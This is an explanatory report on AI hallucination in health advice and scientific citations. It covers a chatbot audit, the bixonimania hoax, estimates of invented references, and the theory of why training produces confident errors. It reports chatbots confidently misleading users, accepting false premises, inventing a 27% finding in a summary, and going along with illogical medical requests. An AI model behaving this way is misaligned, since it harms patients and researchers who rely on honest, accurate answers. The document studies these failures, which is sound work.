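An answer of this kind can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. It can correctly report that some people doubt the vaccines and that health authorities recommend them, but give both positions the same weight. To notice the error, a reader would have to know how much evidence each side has, which is roughly what the person asking wanted to find out, and checking each sentence would not reveal it.

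The chatbots wrote confidently throughout and added few caveats, so their tone gave readers no warning of errors either. When the team asked for ten scientific references at a time, none of the 25 resulting lists was fully accurate.

The answers were also hard to read. The team measured this with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

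Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. All five chatbots averaged between 30 and 50, a range classed as "difficult" and suitable for someone with a college education. The score depends on sentence and word length, so it doesn't measure accuracy. But difficult prose is typical of medical writing, so it may make an answer more persuasive to people who only partly understand it.

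### Open questions, closed questions and topics

The type of question made a large difference. The full split follows from the published totals and the counts for open questions.

| Type of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 51 | 34 | 40 | 125 |
| Closed | 75 | 41 | 9 | 125 |
| All | 126 | 75 | 49 | 250 |

Of the answers to open questions, 59% were problematic, compared with 40% for closed questions. The gap was wider for highly problematic answers, which made up 32% of answers to open questions and 7% of answers to closed ones.

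One explanation, from Asker Jeukendrup, a sports nutritionist who worked on the audit, is that giving a model more freedom in what it writes leaves more room for speculation and unsupported advice (Jeukendrup, in *When AI gets health questions wrong*). The chance of at least one error also grows with each item in a list, so a chatbot that is equally reliable on every claim could still do worse on lists than on yes-or-no questions.

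Some of the questions also contained a false or doubtful assumption. One asked how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. A good answer would begin by saying that raw milk has no established advantage over pasteurised milk and can carry dangerous bacteria. An answer that begins with a quantity accepts the premise, as the models did when Collins's team asked for a paper about a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the chatbots very rarely challenged a question or admitted to not knowing enough. They refused to answer only twice in 250 attempts. Both refusals came from Meta AI, in response to questions about the best anabolic steroids for building muscle and alternatives to chemotherapy.

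CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives standardised scores by topic, with lower scores being better. Vaccines scored −2.57, cancer −2.12, stem cells +1.25, athletic performance +3.74 and nutrition +4.35. These scores rank the topics but do not measure the share of answers that were problematic. Eickhoff puts that share at roughly a quarter for vaccines and cancer. If so, those two topics account for about 25 of the 124 problematic answers, and the other three account for the remaining 99, or about two-thirds of their 150 answers.

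Eickhoff attributes the gap to differences in the literature. Research on vaccines and cancer is extensive and well organised, while advice on diet and training has less evidence behind it and is full of contradictions online. This fits Galactica's scores, which were highest on equations that appear in the same form in thousands of papers. But the audit cannot rule out other causes. Companies may have taken particular care over vaccines and cancer, where bad advice attracts attention. Experts also disagree more about nutrition, so the ratings there may be less certain.

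The chatbots differed less than some reports suggest. BMJ Group says that Grok gave 29 highly problematic answers out of 50. That is very probably the count of all its problematic answers, because Eickhoff reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. Those figures imply an average of 44% for Gemini and DeepSeek. With only 50 answers per chatbot, chance alone could produce gaps of this size, and the team found no significant difference in overall quality.

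### Provocative questions and old models

Tiller and his colleagues wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or inadvisable treatment. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how often problematic answers occur. Problematic answers to such questions do not show that the chatbots would also answer ordinary questions badly.

Jeukendrup defends the design by arguing that real questions are rarely neutral, because fear, headlines, social media and earlier beliefs shape what people ask. That is a good reason to run such a test, but the result is not an estimate of everyday error, which would require collecting questions that people really ask, in the proportions they ask them. The sample questions in Hedrih (2026), *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, also vary considerably in how provocative they are. "Are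 hepatitis B vaccines effective?" would not mislead anyone, but a question about which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer assumes that some can.

Draelos and colleagues instead rated four chatbots' answers to patients' own requests for medical advice. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers were problematic, and between 5% and 13% were unsafe. Ordinary questions seem to produce a lower rate of problematic answers, although the two teams used different criteria, and the rate is still not small.

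*The risks of AI-generated health advice* gives examples of unsafe answers from what is apparently the same study. One answer recommended that infants drink water. This advice is harmless for almost everyone else, and a chatbot can support it with true statements about hydration. But a young baby's kidneys cannot get rid of extra water quickly, so it dilutes the sodium in the blood, which can cause seizures. Like the rule that collisions conserve velocity, the advice differs from a familiar truth in one detail, in this case the patient's age. Another answer told a user that their heartburn was probably benign without considering their medical history.

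The objection that the models were old is stronger. Hedrih lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The ChatGPT label may be a mistake, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in the free ChatGPT with a newer model in July 2024. All five were well behind the best systems by the time the audit appeared. Companies have also worked on health answers since then. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta involved more than 1,000 physicians in preparing training data for a model released in April 2026, and that OpenAI worked with more than 250 to make its model better at recognising uncertainty and asking follow-up questions.

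The limited evidence available suggests that newer chatbots do better. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) submitted 11 common search queries about an injury to the cartilage on the little-finger side of the wrist, unchanged, to four chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight of the 44 answers were inaccurate or misleading. None was potentially harmful, and none of the eight came from ChatGPT 5.5. The subject is demanding because a scan can show damage to this cartilage that is unrelated to the patient's pain. Still, 11 answers per chatbot are too few to establish that any of them is reliable.

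*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, published in September 2026, evaluated five chatbots' advice on a painful form of nerve damage caused by diabetes and found that all five still gave some unsafe or potentially unsafe advice. The readability of an answer did not indicate its quality. ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Doubao wrote the simplest prose on several measures, but ChatGPT generally scored highest for content, while Doubao tended to score lower.

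The audit is therefore best read as a record of the mistakes free chatbots could make in early 2025, under pressure and on difficult subjects. It rated only chatbots, so it cannot show whether the same people would have found better answers with a search engine.

### Bixonimania, a disease that does not exist

Unlike Tiller's team, which asked about false claims already in circulation, Osmanovic Thunström made up a new one, so she knew exactly where it had started. According to Smithsonian Magazine, she wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system", so that people could see how a model takes in information and passes it on.

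In early 2024 her team published two blog posts on Medium and two reports on a preprint server, where scientists share papers before peer review. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly caused red and irritated eyes in people who spent too long looking at screens.

The team did little to hide the hoax. Chris Stokel-Walker described the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026, and Mind Matters repeats many of the clues from that report. The lead author was listed as working at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists. In the acknowledgements, the team thanked a professor at The Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and credited funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The papers also stated that "this entire paper is made up". *Scientists make up fake illness with 'lying loser' author* (Agarwal, 2026)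 explains that the author's name means "The Lying Loser".

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that within weeks, chatbots were citing the condition to users who described matching symptoms. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini described it as a real condition "caused by excessive exposure to blue light", according to Agarwal.

This mechanism is false because the disease it explains does not exist. The explanation sounds right because each part is familiar. Screens emit blue light, and companies sell glasses that filter it. People who work at screens do get sore eyes, but largely because they blink less and their eyes dry out. A reader with sore eyes might take the matching symptoms as confirmation of the diagnosis and then choose the wrong remedy, such as filtered glasses, when regular breaks would help more.

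The chatbots' answers left out almost all of the clues that the disease was invented. Anyone who opened the papers could have noticed the mention of Starfleet Academy without knowing any medicine. Someone who read only a chatbot's summary had just the disease's name as a clue. Doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions and would not give it to an eye disease, but noticing this takes some knowledge of medical vocabulary.

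The hoax then entered the scientific literature when three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India cited the preprints as genuine sources in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal published by Springer Nature. The paper was later retracted, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The citation alone does not show whether the researchers found the preprints themselves or took the reference from a chatbot, but nobody involved in writing or reviewing the paper seems to have read the preprints closely.

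A reader who checked that citation would have found that the preprints existed and supported the claim about bixonimania. Existence and support are the two things readers usually check, but neither shows whether the source itself is true.

### Why retrieval passed the hoax on

Retrieval is a common remedy for invented facts, but in this case it probably brought the invented fact to users. A chatbot that described the disease within weeks of the first posts most likely found them through a web search, because a new model takes longer than that to train, test and release.

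The process has a few steps. The software turns the user's question into a search, ranks the documents or passages it finds, and puts the best ones into the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on them. Many systems rank passages by converting the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called vectors, that represent their meaning. The similarity of a question q and a passage d is then

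similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. A fake paper about bixonimania is an excellent match for a question about bixonimania. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the passage is true. Search engines also consider a site's reputation, but that would have helped the hoax, because preprint servers mostly carry honest work.

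An invented name makes the problem worse. A false paper about asthma would compete with many thousands of sound ones, but before the hoax became known, the only documents about bixonimania were the team's own and those that had copied from them. Doctors don't write articles to say that an unheard-of disease does not exist, so a search could find no contrary evidence. The two preprints and two blog posts also look like four independent sources that agree, although a single team wrote them all, and the peer-reviewed Cureus paper would have looked like a fifth.

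It is less clear why the models overlooked the text's admission that the disease was invented. They may never have received it. Retrieval systems often split a document into passages and pass on only the most relevant, and a passage about symptoms may not include the acknowledgements or the admission. Or the models may have received the clues but given them too little weight. In either case, an automatic check that compared the answer with its sources would have approved it, because the answer reported them faithfully.

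*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* quotes Mahmud Omar, who studies medical uses of AI, telling *Nature* that models hallucinate more when a text looks professional and reads as though a doctor had written it. A plausible reason is that, in the training text, whatever follows a hospital note or a journal abstract, such as a referral letter or a later paper, nearly always treats it as true, so a model learns to do the same. Trusting such documents is usually sensible, and doctors rely on each other's notes every day. But the style is easy to copy, and a language model can now produce it on request.

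Chatbots have also accepted false claims in other experiments. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a study published in the Lancet in January 2026, in which the most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims as true and the least reliable accepted more than half. Eickhoff cites another study in which chatbots repeated and elaborated on made-up medical terms that researchers had put in their questions, without needing a false document as a source. A third study, published in October 2025, found that models initially went along with illogical medical requests in up to 100% of cases. The researchers blamed training that puts helpfulness ahead of logical consistency.

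Collins's team had to instruct GPT-5.1 to rely on fringe physics papers before it gave fringe answers, but a handful of web pages was enough for chatbots to describe bixonimania without any such instruction. This is probably because those pages had little competing material, whereas ordinary questions about gravitational waves lead to a large mainstream literature that a few bad papers cannot outweigh. A newcomer to a field should therefore be most careful with an unfamiliar term that turns up in only a few places.

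A user can guard against this by looking for the disease in a standard medical reference or on a national health service's website. A chatbot could do the same and treat a missing entry as a warning. But a newly discovered disease would also be missing, so the chatbot should say that the evidence is thin, because denying that the disease exists would sometimes be wrong.

The hoax no longer works as a test, at least for chatbots that search the web, because a search now brings up articles about the experiment. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* told listeners that several popular chatbots might have given the misdiagnosis "if you'd asked last year". A chatbot that rejects bixonimania today may be relying on such coverage, so only a new invented disease would show whether it has become better at judging sources.

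### Right diagnoses with poor reasons

A medical answer can also be correct when its explanation is wrong, as with GPT-3.5 and the carts. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, on picture quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine. It chose the right diagnosis about as often as physicians did, but its reasoning was flawed in more than a third of the cases it got right, most often because it had misread the image. GPT-4V is long out of date, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current models.

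Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models in 2025 on 29 cases based on the Merck Manual, a standard medical reference. They revealed each case in stages, as a doctor would encounter it. At first, each model received little more than the patient's age, sex and symptoms and had to produce a *differential diagnosis*, the set of conditions that could explain the symptoms. According to Eickhoff, the models failed to give the right set more than 80% of the time. Once they had examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90%.

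The researchers concluded that doctors stay uncertain and refine the list of possible diagnoses as evidence arrives, whereas models "collapse prematurely into single answers". This weakens the explanation even when the answer is right. In an invented example, 60 of 100 women with the same abdominal pain have a stomach infection, 30 have appendicitis and 10 have an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. A chatbot that always answers "stomach infection", and explains how well the symptoms fit, will be right 60 times. But the symptoms fit the other two conditions equally well, so the explanation gives no reason to prefer the infection, and a reader who doesn't know the alternatives won't notice that they are missing.

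The study did not grade the models' written reasons, so it is only indirect evidence about those reasons. Its 80% figure counts failures to list the possible diagnoses at an early stage, although the Philadelphia Inquirer's wording, that the models "got it wrong 80% of the time", sounds like four wrong diagnoses out of five. The early stage matters a great deal for lay users because someone typing symptoms into a chatbot at home rarely has examination findings or laboratory results to add.

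## Invented references in the scientific literature

Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) that about 147,000 references to nonexistent works entered four large research archives in 2025. The newest language models rarely invent references, but many people still use weaker models. Citing a real paper for a claim it does not support is a more persistent error.

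### How a model puts a reference together

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) examines the parts of a reference that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote when asked for recent papers on RFM analysis. Marketers use RFM analysis to sort customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy.

| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora | At least two of the surnames come from a real study |
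| Year | 2010 | Made up |
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | The opening, up to the colon, comes from another real title |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal |
| Volume, issue and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | Made up |

The model writes such a reference from left to right, one token at a time. The requested format puts surnames first, and the likeliest surnames belong to people who publish on marketing. A year comes next because the format has one there. The title then has to suit the topic and the names already on the page, and the journal has to suit the title. Almost any small numbers will do for the volume and pages. At no step does the model check that the parts belong together. (Galactica, the science model whose demo Meta withdrew in 2022, began with the title, but otherwise worked the same way.)

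A reference can be false even when every part of it is plausible. Suppose a small field consists of 50 papers, each with a different lead author. There are 2,500 ways to pair an author with a title, and only 50 of them are real. A model that reproduced every name and title correctly but paired them at random would cite a real paper once in 50 attempts, on average.

### Why famous papers come out right

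A model learns which parts of a reference belong together by seeing them together many times. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and looking up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had at least one detail wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

For the papers that existed, Niimi scored how closely the generated reference resembled the true one, with 1 meaning practically identical. The score rose with the number of times other works had cited the paper, which is a rough guide to how often its details appeared in the training text:

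similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations).

The formula gives 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000, so each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2.

Niimi also finds that recall begins to replace invention at about 90 citations, and that near-perfect copies appear from 1,248 citations upwards. The second threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group, so it doesn't guarantee that references to more heavily cited papers will be accurate. The 2020 paper that named retrieval-augmented generation had 12,218 citations, but GPT-4.1 still got its year and journal wrong.

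The model began to get titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than other details, probably because people mention them in blog posts and lectures as well as in reference lists. It started to get co-authors and journals right only at around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year had almost no relation to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was popular. The prompt may also partly explain this, since it asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four of the faulty references that Niimi prints as typical errors are dated 2023.

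A paper's fame can also cause citation errors. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other people wrote surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined these titles into "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which it credited to Goodfellow's team, though they never wrote it.

Familiarity also matters outside computer science. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. A newcomer who tests a chatbot on the few papers they have heard of will therefore see it at its most accurate, and may then trust it on a narrow question where it is much less accurate.

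### Counting inventions without identifying them

A cited title that appears in no database is suspicious, but a language model didn't necessarily invent it. Authors misspell titles, software misreads them, and databases leave out many obscure publications. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, initially flagged 464 references as suspicious but confirmed only 30 as inventions after checking by hand. The check was cautious, so some of the others may also have been invented.

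Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at the overall share of unmatched titles rather than judging individual references. They measured that share before language models came into wide use and attributed the later excess to the models. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in much the same way, comparing the total with that of a normal summer without having to decide which deaths the heat caused.

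The team collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Software looked up each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with cleaned-up titles reduced it to 1.54%. The team looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar.

The share that still had no match stayed fairly level until late 2022 and then climbed. If b is the old share, u the share in a given month and N the number of references that month, then

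invented references ≈ (u − b) × N.

Suppose an archive receives 100,000 references a month, and the share of titles that can't be matched has risen from 0.5% to 0.8%, or from 500 to 800. About 500 of the 800 are probably ordinary errors, but nobody can tell which. Any one of the 800 therefore has a 37.5% chance (300 in 800) of being invented. The increase is enough to estimate the total number of invented references, but it would be a poor basis for accusing an author.

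The table gives the team's estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data.

| Archive | Contents | Invented references | Roughly one in | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social sciences, law and humanities | 1.91% | 50 | 767 |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 260 | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 480 | 478 |

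Zhao and colleagues extended these trends to December to get their 2025 total of 146,932. This total is not precise to the last few digits, because it depends on that projection and on the assumption that the old error rate would otherwise have stayed the same. Increased output from paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) could also have raised the number of unmatched titles. But there is good evidence that language models are the main cause. The rise appears in all four archives, even though different software extracted the references, and it is larger in fields and papers whose wording shows more signs of AI.

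The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit that produced a much lower figure. In The Lancet, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues marked 4,046 of 97.1 million references in PubMed Central as fabricated. Their rate at the end of 2025 was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 references to a paper, that is 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive. Topaz's team flagged individual references and so had to be surer of each one, which probably explains part of the gap, but a 20-fold difference still leaves the true number very uncertain.

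Both teams found that invented references rose steeply from mid-2024. Topaz's team notes that a paper typically takes 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. This delay cannot fully explain the timing, because preprints go online within days and invented references in them began rising no earlier. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise was caused by the arrival of AI search tools and AI research assistants that compile references automatically.

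### A few in each paper

Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread across many papers, with a few in each, rather than coming mostly from a handful of careless authors. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Some papers do contain many, such as a urology paper in Topaz's audit in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated.

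Spot checks are less useful when only a few references are invented, as they are when errors in calculations are rare. If one of a paper's 40 references is invented, a reader who looks up five at random has only a 12.5% chance of finding it.

Inexperienced authors are more likely to let an invented reference through, because they know less of the literature and are less likely to notice a false title. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers than senior authors on comparable papers, and people who wrote alone or in small teams included invented references more often. The real scientists named in invented references tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Michael Black predicted something like this after testing Galactica in 2022.

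### What moderators, editors and referees let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before they go online. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found 4.5 times the rate of invented references seen in accepted ones. But rejections are rare compared with acceptances, so 78.8% of nonexistent citations still reached the site. The moderators were not looking for them. They were rejecting manuscripts for other faults, and invented references often go along with those.

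Journals caught an even smaller share. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Rates were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth. There was no clear pattern among the rest, so readers can infer little from a journal's standing.

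Even researchers who study language models miss these references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. The numbers are smaller in computing education but also rising. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main US conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

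An invented reference can look real once it has been published, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that lead to no publication. Their method accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would have counted a frequently cited invention as genuine. A reader who searches for a title should therefore look for a copy of the work or a publisher's page, rather than rely on an entry in the search results.

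### How often models invent references

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then tried to find all 636 works the models cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

In a much larger audit from March 2026, Naser asked ten models without retrieval the same questions about four fields and checked 69,557 citations against three databases. The share classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

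These rates depend heavily on how strict the matching is. Naser gave each citation a score of

100 × (0.6T + 0.2A + 0.2Y),

where T measures how many words its title shares with a real one, A does the same for the authors' names, and Y is agreement on the year. Anything below 80 counted as invented. Suppose a model gets the authors and year right but leaves off the last four words of a ten-word title. The score is 36 + 20 + 20 = 76, so a real paper counts as an invention. A citation with the right title, the right year and entirely wrong authors gets 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 and counts as real.

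Most of the supposed inventions were near misses of the first kind. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and 71 were genuine. With the cut-off lowered to 65, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the average over all citations falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. These lower figures better indicate how often the models cite a paper that does not exist.

Under the strict rule, 74.1% of references were classed as invented when models were asked for recent papers, compared with 55.0% for classic ones. This fits Niimi's results, because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. Both figures are above the overall average, probably because some of the audit's other prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from. The rate was also higher for structural engineering (50.1%) than for AI and language processing (26.6%). Engineers publish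 more of their work in subscription journals, which a model is less likely to have seen in training.

In a further 3,030 replies, the models gave no references when the prompts told them not to cite any papers or authors. Naser concludes that users cause models to invent references by asking for citations. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it did not test what models do when the prompt doesn't mention references.

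Naser's most useful result is that a title is more likely to be real when several models name it. Titles named by only one model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for those named by two models and 95.6% for those named by three or more. Different models tend to reproduce the same real title if it appears often in training text, but they seldom invent the same one because there are countless plausible titles. Asking a single model the same question three times also helps identify real titles. Those that came up only once were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that came up at least twice.

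Filtering references by agreement between models favours famous papers and discards obscure ones that only one model cited correctly. Models from the same company also tend to cite the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Searching for a title directly is quicker than asking three chatbots.

Naser left out the largest models of the time, and newer models have improved a great deal. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to more recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some of the 20 models they tested still invented references.

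Better models have not yet reduced the rate of invented references in published papers. Topaz's team counted 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the first seven weeks of 2026, the highest rate in its data. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* reports Topaz's explanation that more people now use language models, including older ones. If a model invents references a tenth as often but authors use it for twenty times as many references, the number of invented references doubles. Papers also appear months after their authors write them, so the effect of the newest models may not show up until 2027.

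### A real paper and a finding it does not contain

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems to learn what the participants thought about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper.

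The summary also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018, the kind of detail Niimi found least reliable. Anyone who looked up the reference would have found that the article, authors and journal were real, and might have taken the wrong year for a typing error. Illingworth thinks a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked, and admits that a summary of somebody else's paper would have raised no doubts.

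By November, chatbots were hardly ever giving Illingworth invented references. The usual problem had become overstatement, such as reporting a correlation as a cause or presenting a study's stated limitation as a key finding. This is one person's experience, but Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the originals, though the Claude models stayed close to them. In one part of the study, three models' summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as experts' summaries of the same articles.

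Web search reduces citations of nonexistent works much more than it reduces claims that the cited source doesn't support. HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives these results on research questions for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025.

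| Type of error | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | 38.6% | 7% |
| The source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search cut the first error more than fivefold and the second less than threefold. If both rows cover the same claims, at least 22.5% of those claims still had a real source that did not support them. Retrieval supplies a real document, but the model writes its own sentence about it, and that sentence can go beyond the document. The leading models of late 2026 probably make both errors less often.

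Aljamaan and Malki (2024) found the same split in an earlier test of six medical chatbots. A third of the 500 references they collected had a false title, but 62% did not match the subject of the question. Elicit and SciSpace, which are built to search research papers, made very few errors. Bing's chatbot did about as badly as ChatGPT, even though it could search the web.

### What a title search catches and what takes reading

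| Error | Does a title search expose it? | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | Yes | Nothing |
| The title is real but the authors are wrong | Only if the reader compares the names | The catalogue entry |
| A real paper does not contain the figure | No | A copy of the paper to search for the figure |
| The claim overstates a real finding | No | An understanding of the paper's methods |
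| The cited paper is itself false | No | Knowledge of the subject from elsewhere |

*Testing Our Foundations* reports an example of the second error, a reference with a real title and the right conference but a list of prominent researchers who had not written the paper. A quick search would have missed the error, and so would Naser's scoring rule if the year was also right. The last row covers cases like the peer-reviewed paper that cited preprints about bixonimania, the invented eye disease.

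A non-specialist can check for the third error without understanding the paper, by searching Illingworth's article for "27". Illingworth recommends asking the chatbot to quote the exact sentence that supports each claim. The chatbot can invent the quotation too, but the reader can search the source for it just as easily. Overstatement is harder to check, because even if the quoted sentence is there, the reader still has to know whether the study was designed to show a cause.

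The other obstacle to checking references is time. Illingworth allows about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and ten to read around it. For a paper with 40 references, that is between 80 minutes and nearly seven hours. Software can do the title searches, and Zhao and colleagues expect such tools to reduce citations to nonexistent works if publishers adopt them. They think unsupported citations are already more common, and reliable methods for detecting those are still in development.

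### New rules in 2026

In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would ban authors for a year if their papers contained invented references or other obvious signs of unchecked AI text, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, argued that if authors clearly had not checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

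Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) collects the objections. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked what happens when only one co-author can read the language of a reference. His point is fair for judging what a source says, but the other co-authors can check that it exists without knowing the language. Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute, thought the penalty too harsh for a single slip in a long paper. Most affected papers have only a few invented references, so many of the authors at risk will have been careless only once or twice. However, under Dietterich's announcement, the penalty requires incontrovertible evidence, and an unmatched title alone is not enough.

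Publishers have been slow to correct papers already in print. At the time of the audit by Topaz's team, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. These include review articles, which doctors' organisations use when they write clinical guidelines. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

*人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports that some Chinese journals went further in October. The history journal *Shilin* banned AI-generated references that authors had not verified. *Science Technology and Engineering* declared fabricated references serious misconduct. Its definition of fabricated references includes real works that authors deliberately cite for claims the works do not contain, and long lists of works that authors have not read. The journal will withdraw affected papers and refuse submissions from all of their authors for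 three to five years, or permanently in the worst cases. Its editors will have to read the cited papers to enforce the rule on real works.

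## Why training produces confident wrong explanations

Several stages of training contribute to the false mechanisms, numbers and references in these cases. Predicting text teaches a model the style of science more reliably than the facts. Developers then compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", and train them on ratings from people who cannot always tell a right answer from a wrong one. A model that has to justify an answer will also usually produce reasons for it, even when the answer is wrong.

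### Facts that appear only once

Millions of papers put units after numbers and use the same few verbs to introduce a mechanism, but a particular melting point or date may appear in only one. Galactica scored high on famous equations and low on biomedical facts, which is consistent with this difference.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the point about rare facts into a mathematical argument. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

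The argument links writing statements to judging them. Any language model can serve as a judge, because it gives every statement a probability. Suppose that a topic has V valid statements and E plausible false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Now test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the kind of text the model learned from, and half false statements picked at random. If the judge is wrong on a share j of this mixture, then the share of false statements in what the model writes is at least

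2j − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the share of the training distribution those statements make up.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date and is wrong only about the true one. True statements make up half of the mixture, so j is 0.5. The judge accepts nothing, so δ is 0, and the formula gives 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually writes a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

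A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. People who write about birthdays nearly always give a date, so the model's calibration error, δ, would be close to 1.

Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A base model's error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

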